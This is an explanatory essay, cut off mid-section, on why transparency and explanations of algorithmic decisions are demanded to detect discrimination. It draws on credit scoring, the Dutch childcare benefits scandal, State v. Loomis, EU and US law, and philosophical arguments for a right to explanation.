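# Transparency and explanation in algorithmic decisions: why they are demanded and where the demand stops

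## Opaque decisions and what it means to explain them

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to check benefit claims, doctors to help choose treatments, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that outsiders, and sometimes the people who run them, cannot follow how they reach a result. Since the 1970s, lawmakers and scholars have argued that such systems should be transparent and that people should get an explanation of decisions made about them, mainly so that discrimination can be detected. Others answer that a system that makes better decisions than people do is worth keeping even if nobody can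 explain it. Part of the disagreement arises because both sides use "transparency" and "explanation" to mean several different things.

### How a score becomes a decision

Consumer credit is one of the oldest uses, and the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the procedure. A developer collects a sample of past loans, including a fair number that went bad (by a traditional rule of thumb, at least 1,500). The developer then derives possible predictors, sometimes hundreds, from credit records and application forms. A statistical procedure keeps the ones that best predicted repayment and gives each a weight. The lender uses these weights to calculate a score for each new applicant and approves everyone above some cut-off.

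Loan officers often work with hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and may reject an application as soon as it fails one. A scoring system instead lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. It also treats the same data the same way every time, and it costs little more to run on a few million cases than on a few hundred.

Take an invented lender that computes

S = 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 15 × missed payments + 10 × postcode band

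where the postcode band is 0, 1 or 2, and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Ana earns 30,000 euros a year, has missed one payment and lives in band 0. Her score is 60 − 15 + 0 = 45, so the lender refuses her. With a clean payment record she would have scored exactly 60 and got the loan. She would also have got it with an income of 37,500 euros, or with her actual income and her actual missed payment at an address in band 2, where she would have scored 65.

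Suppose most members of the city's ethnic minority live in band 0. The postcode band then carries a good deal of information about ethnicity, even though the lender never asks about it. An input that carries information about a protected trait, such as ethnicity, is called a proxy.

Real systems are rarely this small, and some have thousands of inputs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees now dominate the benchmarks for credit models. These programs add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. Language models can make the decision too. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), researchers gave a language model loan applications that differed in credit score, income and the ethnic association of the applicant's name, and restricted its output to one letter for "approve" or another for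 "deny". In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count predictive models, language models that write assessments, and agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions as decision systems, because operators can use the opacity of any of them to avoid answering for their own choices.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results: its owners keep it secret, most people lack the technical training to read it, or it is so complex that even experts cannot follow it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that she wanted to match each form of opacity to the measures that could prevent harm from it.

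Secrecy is the only kind of opacity that needs to trouble Ana. Her lender's formula has three inputs and requires only school arithmetic, but if the lender keeps it secret, it is as opaque to her as any neural network. Organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood and that competitors would copy it. New York City's education officials have used both arguments to justify keeping parts of the school admissions lottery secret from parents.

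Cofone and Strandburg think the gaming argument holds less often than its users suggest. On their account, disclosure creates a serious risk only if the inputs are loose enough stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about, the person can easily change them, and the change raises the score without making the person any more deserving. Ana, for example, cannot undo a missed payment already on her record, and if she pays her bills on time from now on, she becomes a better borrower, which is what the lender wants. But giving a cousin's address in band 2 is easy and adds 20 points without changing her chance of repaying. So the lender has a plausible reason to hide only one of the three inputs, the address, which is the one that anybody worried about discrimination would most want to see.

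Cofone and Strandburg accept that a company selling a ready-made product may need some trade secret protection to earn back its investment. They see no such need when a public agency builds its own system, and little when it commissions one, because the contract price already covers the development.

Lack of training, unlike secrecy, remains an obstacle after the code is published. An applicant who cannot read code can do nothing with several thousand lines of it. To address this, *The Tyranny of Data* (2016) suggests better education in computing and independent experts to advise the people affected. To reduce secrecy, it suggests laws that push decision-makers towards open-source software, but it admits that companies and governments have strong interests in keeping their software closed.

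Neither remedy addresses the opacity that comes from complexity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls this form "cognitive mismatch" because a machine-learning model results from mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions, and people do not reason that way. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, the operator sees what goes in and what comes out ("credit denied"), but often not which parts of the input mattered. The designers may not know either, because the behaviour emerges from the interaction of their code with the training data, and nobody wrote it down as a rule. *The Tyranny of Data* proposes using simpler models, though these may be less accurate.

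According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes two kinds of "black box": models too complex for anyone to understand, and proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect. In practice, a system can be both. Cofone and Strandburg point out that complexity is also partly a choice, since whoever builds the system decides what type of model to use.

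### What people mean by transparency

Transparency means that information about a system is available to those with a stake in it. People use the word for at least four different things.

| Kind of transparency | What Ana's lender would release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that a computer score decided the application | Everything about how and why |
| Disclosure of data, code or rules | The formula, the threshold, the past loans behind the weights | Whether the reader can make sense of it |
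| Publication of results | Approval and default rates for each band or ethnic group | Why any one applicant got her result |
| Explanation of a decision | "You were 15 points short; the missed payment cost you 15" | How the lender treats everyone else |

They also serve different people. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish among the people a system judges, the general public, and commercial competitors, and conclude that disclosure need not be all or nothing. A lender could show its code to an inspector, publish its error rates, and tell Ana only about her own case.

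The distinction that matters most for the later legal disputes is between explaining a system and explaining a decision. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) distinguishes model-based explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from subject-based explanations, which account for what it did with one person's facts. For Ana's lender the two are nearly the same, because anyone with the formula and her three numbers can work out her result. The difference grows with the size of the model. A complete description of a model with thousands of inputs may leave a reader unable to say why it turned down a particular applicant. A French decree of 2017, which Edwards and Veale discuss, is an example of a subject-based duty. On request, a public authority must state how and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what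 operations it performed, and which parameters it applied to the person's situation, with their weights where appropriate.

Not every true statement about a decision explains it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" to a parent's "because I said so", since both give a reason of sorts but no insight. They require an explanation to bear on the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, offers a more exact test. Explaining an event, at least in part, means naming factors without which it would have gone differently, and choosing them to suit the context in which someone asks.

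The missed payment, Ana's income and her address all made a difference to the lender's refusal. A letter that mentions only the missed payment would be accurate and would help her next time, but it would not tell her that her address counted. If she wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly, she needs a different explanation of the same decision.

### Models that people can read, and explanations added later

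Ana's formula is an interpretable model, which means a person can follow it from the inputs to the result. A short decision tree, a handful of yes-or-no questions answered in order, is also interpretable. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many decision systems in use are interpretable, and that the general problem of opacity is therefore easy to overstate.

When nobody can read a model directly, its operator has to use a second method to produce an after-the-fact ("post-hoc") explanation, either by studying the model from outside or by simplifying it. The explanation may divide the score among the inputs or describe what would have had to be different for the result to change. Either kind can look exactly like an explanation read off an interpretable model. But the statement that the missed payment lowered Ana's score by 15 points is part of her lender's formula,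 while the same statement about a boosted-tree model is an estimate and might be wrong.

The second method usually produces a list of numbers, which, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* remarks, neither loan officers nor applicants read. Researchers have therefore begun to have language models turn the numbers into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examines two versions of this idea. In one, the language model receives the list and must keep the inputs in the right order of importance. In the other, it must work out the order without the list. If a language model wrote Ana's letter from such a list, the letter would describe one method's estimate of what another model did. It would probably read well, and fluent text is persuasive whether or not it matches the decision.

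### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as ethnicity or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

Ana's lender applies one formula to everybody, but an applicant in band 2 with her income and missed payment gets the loan, and most of the minority lives in band 0. If the lender included the band only because it seemed to predict repayment, this may be indirect discrimination, depending on whether the lender can justify using it. That depends on how much the band adds to the prediction and whether the lender could do as well without it. If the lender chose the band to keep minority applicants out, it is treating them worse because of their ethnicity, which is direct discrimination. The formula is the same in both cases, so reading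 it would not show which occurred.

Edwards and Veale expect most bias in algorithms to be unintentional. A model trained on past decisions picks up their patterns. For example, a hiring system may undervalue women because the firm has hired few of them. Leaving the protected trait out of the data does not prevent this, because other data may correlate with it. According to the Federal Reserve, American credit records do not identify race, ethnicity, sex or religion, but they do contain current and previous home addresses.

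### Where the demand came from

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American stores and finance companies, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used it. In 1974, as Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* recounts, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act made it illegal to deny credit because of sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion and other grounds in 1976. American lenders must also tell rejected applicants why they were refused.

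In Europe, the question arose over government files. According to the *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980) of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, public debate took off in 1974, when the press revealed SAFARI, a project to use the social security number as a single identifier across all public files. People feared that the state could then link the files and hunt down anyone it liked. The government restricted new links between files and appointed a commission, whose work led to the law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public authorities and private bodies from making such a profile the sole basis of a decision. Article 3 gave every person the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

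This rule was written when the problem it addressed hardly existed. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to a parliamentary report that examined "crime coefficients" in the United States. The report raised concerns about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", while conceding that human decisions are fallible too. Parliament extended the government's draft, which had covered only courts and public administration, to private bodies.

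Few countries followed until the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The European Commission's reasons, quoted in Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000), were that institutions might come to decide about people from their "data shadow" alone, and that officials might defer to a machine whose results looked objective. Article 15 of the directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and article 12 gave them a right to "knowledge of the logic involved". The European Parliament had also proposed a version of the French right to contest the reasoning, but it was dropped in the negotiations. For two decades hardly anyone went to court over either article.

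The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applicable since 2018, kept both rights. The first became article 22, and the second became a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation also restored a right to contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and lawyers have disputed ever since whether the regulation gives a right to an explanation.

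## The argument that discrimination cannot be found or remedied without transparency

The most common argument for transparency is a practical one. Someone whom an algorithmic decision system has treated worse because of ethnicity or sex has to take several steps to put it right, and secrecy or complexity can stop her at each of them. She must

1. learn that a system played a part in the decision,
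2. suspect that it treats people like her worse,
3. trace the difference to an input or a design choice,
4. prove it to a court or a regulator, and
5. obtain a remedy.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, argues that opaque decisions make it hard for people to judge whether they have suffered discrimination. To address this problem, the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched in May 2018, asks governments to disclose where they use machine learning, explain in accessible terms how the systems reach decisions, and avoid black-box systems in high-risk uses.

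Those demands go well beyond notice. Whether the argument supports all of them depends on what each step requires.

### What a refused applicant can see

An applicant can learn from one sentence on a form that a computer score played a part in a decision, but it is much harder to suspect unequal treatment, as the example of Ana's lender shows. Ana's finances give her 45 of the 60 points she needs, and each postcode band adds 10. Suppose 1,000 people with the same finances as Ana apply, 200 of them from the city's ethnic minority.

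| | Band 0 (45 points) | Band 1 (55 points) | Band 2 (65 points) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 160 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Majority applicants | 160 | 240 | 400 | 50% |

Because of the postcode alone, majority applicants are five times as likely to get the loan as minority applicants with the same finances. A prejudiced loan officer may say something that reveals his bias, but Ana sees only her own result. Even if she compared results with the others who were turned down, she would find that most of them (400 out of 580) belong to the majority.

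A system can also discriminate without any suspicious input. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, describes an employer that trains a program to find "good" employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and are therefore late more often, the program will rate them lower even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else. The fault lies in what the employer told the program to predict, so a list of inputs would not reveal it.

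The table would let Ana suspect discrimination, although it doesn't explain any decision. American mortgage lenders have to report the race of applicants and the outcome of each application, and the figures are public, so campaigners can point to a pattern. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that in 2023 applicants of colour were still refused more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. For most other consumer credit, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, so often nobody holds the figures. Researchers who found bias in American criminal risk scores and in a health-care program also worked from results.

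To trace a difference to its cause, somebody usually has to examine the system itself. A British medical school built a program to sort applications by imitating its staff's past choices. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had done. In the 1980s, two of the school's lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, whose investigators found that it deducted points for being a woman or having a non-European name. The rejected applicants could not have discovered this themselves, but they did not need to, because investigators with access could do it for them.

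### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands it took years for anyone to get that access. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents qualified. From 2013 its benefits office ran a program that learned from earlier cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these staff got no information about why the program had picked a case.

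If a check found that parents had left out a document or failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, the office often reclaimed a whole year's benefit, which for many families came to tens of thousands of euros. It also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them an ordinary repayment plan. Families lost their homes, and marriages broke up. The government at first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. People with a migration background were heavily over-represented among them.

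The scandal came to light through the cases of some 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The office stopped their benefits in 2014 on suspicion of fraud, and Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, began to challenge the decisions. The national ombudsman criticised the office in 2017, and from 2018 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, uncovered the rest. Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages of blacked-out text. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the office had used nationality in its risk scoring, and called this unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December, the government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million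 euros.

The case supports the argument from secrecy, because no one could challenge the scoring while the parents did not know that a program had scored them or that nationality counted. It gives weaker support to a right to an explanation of each decision. An official could truthfully have explained the demand for repayment by citing the missing document. The discrimination occurred earlier, in the choice of whom to check. An explanation would have exposed it only if it had covered that choice, and the people who did uncover it needed files and the power to demand them.

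The program was also only part of the problem. The Eindhoven families came to the office's attention because a fraud team suspected their agency, and the rule that families lost the whole benefit over a small fault came from officials and judges. The highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019.

### Courts that count secrecy against the defendant

Courts dealt with secretive decision-makers long before they dealt with algorithms. Ringelheim explains in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings* that claimants normally have to establish the facts, but discrimination often leaves no material trace, and the discriminator often holds any documents that would show it. Beale's training paper on equality law describes a further problem with indirect discrimination. The claimant has to show that a rule disadvantages others who share her protected trait, but the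 employer may hold the data needed to show this or may never have collected it.

The main ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on opaque pay systems is the *Danfoss* case of 1989. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a wage group the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for things like training and flexibility. Employees could not tell how these criteria had affected their own pay, but they could show that women earned 6.85% less than men on average, according to Salamon's teaching material on the case. The court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women are paid less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory (quoted in Sand, 2021, *Proving discrimination*). The court reasoned that women would otherwise have no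 effective way to enforce equal pay.

That reasoning applies regardless of why the system is opaque, so an employer that cannot explain its own model should fare no better than one that refuses to. In *Danfoss*, the women could rely on a statistic instead of identifying the criterion that held down their pay.

A claimant without statistics has a harder time proving discrimination. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in her forties, applied twice for a job advertised by a German company, Speech Design, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of whoever had got the job. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to know even whether the company had hired anyone. But it added that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts from which a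 national court might presume discrimination, along with others, such as the company's acceptance that she was qualified. The refusal was not enough for the German Federal Labour Court, which dismissed her claim the following year.

An Italian court applied the same idea to an algorithm in December 2020. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts through an app, and those with the best scores could book first. The score depended on how often a rider was available at peak hours and on "reliability", which fell if the rider missed a booked session without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead. Three trade unions sued in Bologna, arguing that the ranking penalised riders who went on strike, since cancelling in advance would have defeated the purpose of the strike. Deliveroo did not show the court how the ranking worked. The court held this against the company, found indirect discrimination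 and awarded the unions 50,000 euros. It noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for some absences, such as those following an accident at work, so it could have taken riders' reasons into account if it had wanted to.

These rulings weaken the claim that nothing can be proved without transparency. In two of the three cases, the claimants won because the other side stayed opaque. But the Danish women had figures for average pay to start from, and the riders knew the booking rules. Ana has neither the approval rates nor the formula, and a court will not ask her lender to justify itself until she presents some sign of discrimination.

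### State v. Loomis

An American court instead let the defendant bear the burden of secrecy. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

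Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe treated the way it weighted its inputs as a trade secret, and he objected that the program took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court denied his request in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers listed in the report, since they came from him or from public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women and a program that ignored this would be less accurate. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the court decided the case without finding out which side was right.

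The court did, however, bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report to carry warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies suggest the program may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the answers can catch wrong data, a common source of wrong scores, but it doesn't help against discrimination. Ana could confirm that her lender has her address right and still not know that she scored 20 points lower for living there than she would have in band 2. Loomis needed the weights to test his objection, and no explanation written for him could have replaced them. An expert bound to confidentiality could have examined them without revealing Northpointe's method to competitors. The court warned judges to be careful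 with the scores but gave them no way to tell which scores are wrong.

### The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit

The oldest working version of the demand for explanation is the duty to tell rejected credit applicants why they were rejected, which Congress added to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The Senate committee that reported on the change expected it to teach applicants where they fell short, and to discourage discrimination because lenders would know in advance that they had to explain their decisions. This deterrent, if it works, affects the lender before the decision, so it does not depend on any victim completing the five steps.

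Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a statement of reasons that is "specific" and gives the "principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Lenders comply with reason codes, which are short standard phrases attached to the inputs of a scoring model, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender identifies the inputs that lost the applicant the most points and prints the phrases for the top few. The regulation's official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

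The commentary accepts at least two baselines for measuring points lost: the average among applicants who only just passed and the average among all applicants. With invented averages for Ana's lender, the two baselines give different answers.

| Input | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 64 | 72 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −9 | −12 |
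| Postcode band | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Ana lost the most points on her address (8) when compared with applicants who barely passed, but the most on her income (12) when compared with all applicants, with her address a distant second. A lender with three inputs could list them all in its letter, but one with several hundred must leave out nearly all of them, so its choice of comparison group may determine whether the letter mentions her address.

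If the address appears, Ana has the clue she lacked, and she can ask a lawyer or a regulator to look into it. She still would not learn from the letter how people at other addresses fared. The commentary does not even require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Reason codes therefore help with tracing, but only when the input that caused the harm is near the top of the list and recognisable as suspicious.

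Complex models make this duty harder to meet, because a lender may not know which inputs mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes circulars explaining how it reads the law. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the bureau concluded that lenders must state the specific reasons for an adverse decision even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. A lender therefore may not use a model if it cannot give accurate reasons for the model's refusals. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest phrase on its sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

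The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. In its entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, dates the withdrawal to 12 May and mentions 67 withdrawn guidance documents in all. The act and the regulation did not change, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but the withdrawal removed the regulator's plain statement that complexity is no excuse for failing to do so.

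A later and more fundamental change came in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, in which the CFPB (2026) amended Regulation B in three respects but left the duty to state reasons unchanged. The most important amendment removed the "effects test", which made lenders liable for disparate impact, the American term for roughly what is elsewhere called indirect discrimination. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The bureau now maintains that ECOA never provided for such liability. It received some 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

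For an applicant like Ana in the United States, this defeats the last step of the argument. Her letter may still name her address, but the bureau reads ECOA as giving her a claim only if the lender meant to disadvantage her group. Neither the formula nor a reason code shows what the lender meant. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already turned its supervision towards direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is more likely to be in emails and design documents than in anything a lender sends to applicants.

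Disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The gap is therefore widest for credit cards, personal loans and much car finance. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes to Regulation B.

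### Colorado's law of 2026

Colorado has tried to extend notice and review beyond credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaces a 2024 law that would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and give people the reasons for adverse decisions, but that never took effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

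Under the new law, an organisation must tell people that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language the decision and the part the system played. By then it must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data behind the result. The person can have wrong data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. She can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organisation may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

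The Colorado law solves the problem of notice and gives some help with wrong data. It helps the applicant trace the decision less than ECOA does, because it requires a description of the system's role but not of which facts about her counted. The law does require that the human reviewer be able to learn the principal factors behind the output, which an employer need not tell the rejected candidate. Lenders must still give the reasons federal law requires, and a federal notice can also satisfy the Colorado duty if it covers what Colorado requires.

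California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and cover fewer people but give them more detail. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgment, and only to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use. People covered by the rules can ask how the system processed their information to reach its output.

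How much Coloradans will learn depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January. In response to a draft of 6 October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months' grace once the final rules are out (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), while the privacy group EPIC and two allied organisations asked for stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem, so a candidate who never gets her notice cannot sue over it. She can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, where using an automated system is no defence, but she must first find evidence of discrimination.

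## The argument that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Suppose Ana's lender stops using postcodes and scores applicants only on income and missed payments. Her 45 points still fall short of the unchanged cut-off of 60, but anyone with the same finances would now get the same score at any address. If the lender refuses her without giving a reason, she has no grounds to complain of discrimination. Several philosophers hold that institutions like this one still owe people an explanation of their decisions, although they base the duty on different things.

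### Informed self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the most detailed argument and begins with two cases. In one, from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, police officers arrest Josef K. Nobody ever tells him the charge or the rules of the court, and about a year later officials execute him.

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a system called IMPACT to identify poor teachers. Only eight per cent of the city's eighth-graders were performing at grade level in mathematics. Mathematica Policy Research developed the model that scored teachers, and the city used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had been fired, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

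Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Because such limits are a burden, she sets three conditions for them. A limit must protect a weighty, widely shared interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected, including the decision-makers, could reasonably reject it.

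The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that Josef K. lacks entirely. He has no say in the rules, he cannot obey rules he does not know, and once arrested he cannot show that he is innocent.

| Ability | What it allows a person to do | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Put her interests to those who make the rules | The rule and the main reasons for it |
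| Agency | Plan ahead so as to meet the rules | The rule and what generally brings about the result it rewards |
| Accountability | Get mistakes and unfairness corrected | The rule and why it was right to apply it |

Vredenburgh argues that this interest is weighty in hierarchies that people cannot avoid. Those at the top of a hierarchy make the rules and have some discretion in applying them, while knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread across the organisation. Someone at the bottom can therefore suffer from a mistake or an abuse that she is badly placed to notice. This might not matter much if she could go elsewhere, but nobody can opt out of the courts or the tax office, and few people can do without work. Vredenburgh also counts private institutions as unavoidable if they distribute goods that people need for a decent life.

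This argument also applies to decisions made without computers, such as those of the court in Kafka's *The Trial*. Vredenburgh thinks algorithms add to an old problem by giving managers and officials new ways to be opaque.

### What institutions would have to explain

People can explain a decision by giving the decision-maker's motives, the decision's causes, or the reasons that justify it. Vredenburgh asks for the causes and the justifying reasons, both tied to the institution's rules.

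A justifying explanation, which she calls "normative", states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. Her model is the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency must publish its reasons for a proposed rule before it asks the public to comment. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission sought comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. If it had asked whether to keep the requirement without giving its reasons for repeal, most people would have had nothing to base an answer on.

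A causal explanation, as Vredenburgh uses the term, describes what generally produces the outcome that the rule is meant to reward. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as an address in band 2 under the lender's original formula. Vredenburgh would have the lender tell Ana what makes borrowers in general more likely to repay, and which of those factors the lender counts. Ana could then work on becoming a better borrower, and would have less reason to give her cousin's address.

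But perhaps people need only evidence that something is wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. Each application had included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, never got an explanation but still filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

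Vredenburgh replies that few applicants have a lawyer for a father. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score will probably not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is doubtful evidence of it. She cannot dispute that reasoning until she hears it. This is a good reply, but in the Behm case the father's legal knowledge made a weak clue useful, and most people would need similar help to use a full explanation.

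### The objection from cost

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about how much an explanation should include. Only experts can use a complete and accurate account of a complicated system, but a simpler account that other people can understand may omit what mattered to the decision. An institution could avoid both problems by tailoring an explanation to each person, but this would be burdensome because it would have to collect a great deal of information about people and document every detail of its decisions.

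She responds by asking less of the explanation and giving people help with it. An institution need only describe its rules at a high level, showing roughly how inputs relate to results. If it uses a neural network, its developers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether the two agree on new cases. The institution can then keep using the neural network to make decisions and use the simpler model to explain them.

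She supports this with the example of Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that sent out automated debt notices. The system divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. A hypothetical claimant might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the system calculates that the agency overpaid her. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal or irregular work could see what was wrong with their own notices without individual explanations.

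Vredenburgh wants free experts and advocates for people who cannot understand or challenge a decision alone. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. An adviser who hears from many people can also notice patterns that none of them could see individually.

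Some systems may be so complex that any simple description would mislead. Vredenburgh argues that what people are owed then depends on the stakes. If the stakes are low, they have no right to an explanation. An institution that imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements must not use a system whose rules people have no chance of learning to follow. One that distributes benefits, as employers do with jobs, may give a rougher explanation as long as it leaves applicants equally well placed.

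Dismissal is a serious harm, so on this view Washington should have told its teachers in outline what the model rewarded, or not used it. But an outline would not help a teacher whose score was too low because someone had entered her pupils' results wrongly. She would need her own figures to find the error. Vredenburgh would require a fuller justification once there is evidence of unfairness, but a teacher without her figures has little chance of producing that evidence unless an adviser notices the same problem in many cases.

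### Trust and consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), start from consent. Companies that process personal data usually ask people to agree to it, and that agreement carries moral weight only if people know roughly what they are agreeing to. When a system keeps learning, even the company cannot say in advance what the system will infer or how it will use the results, and some writers have concluded that informed consent is no longer possible.

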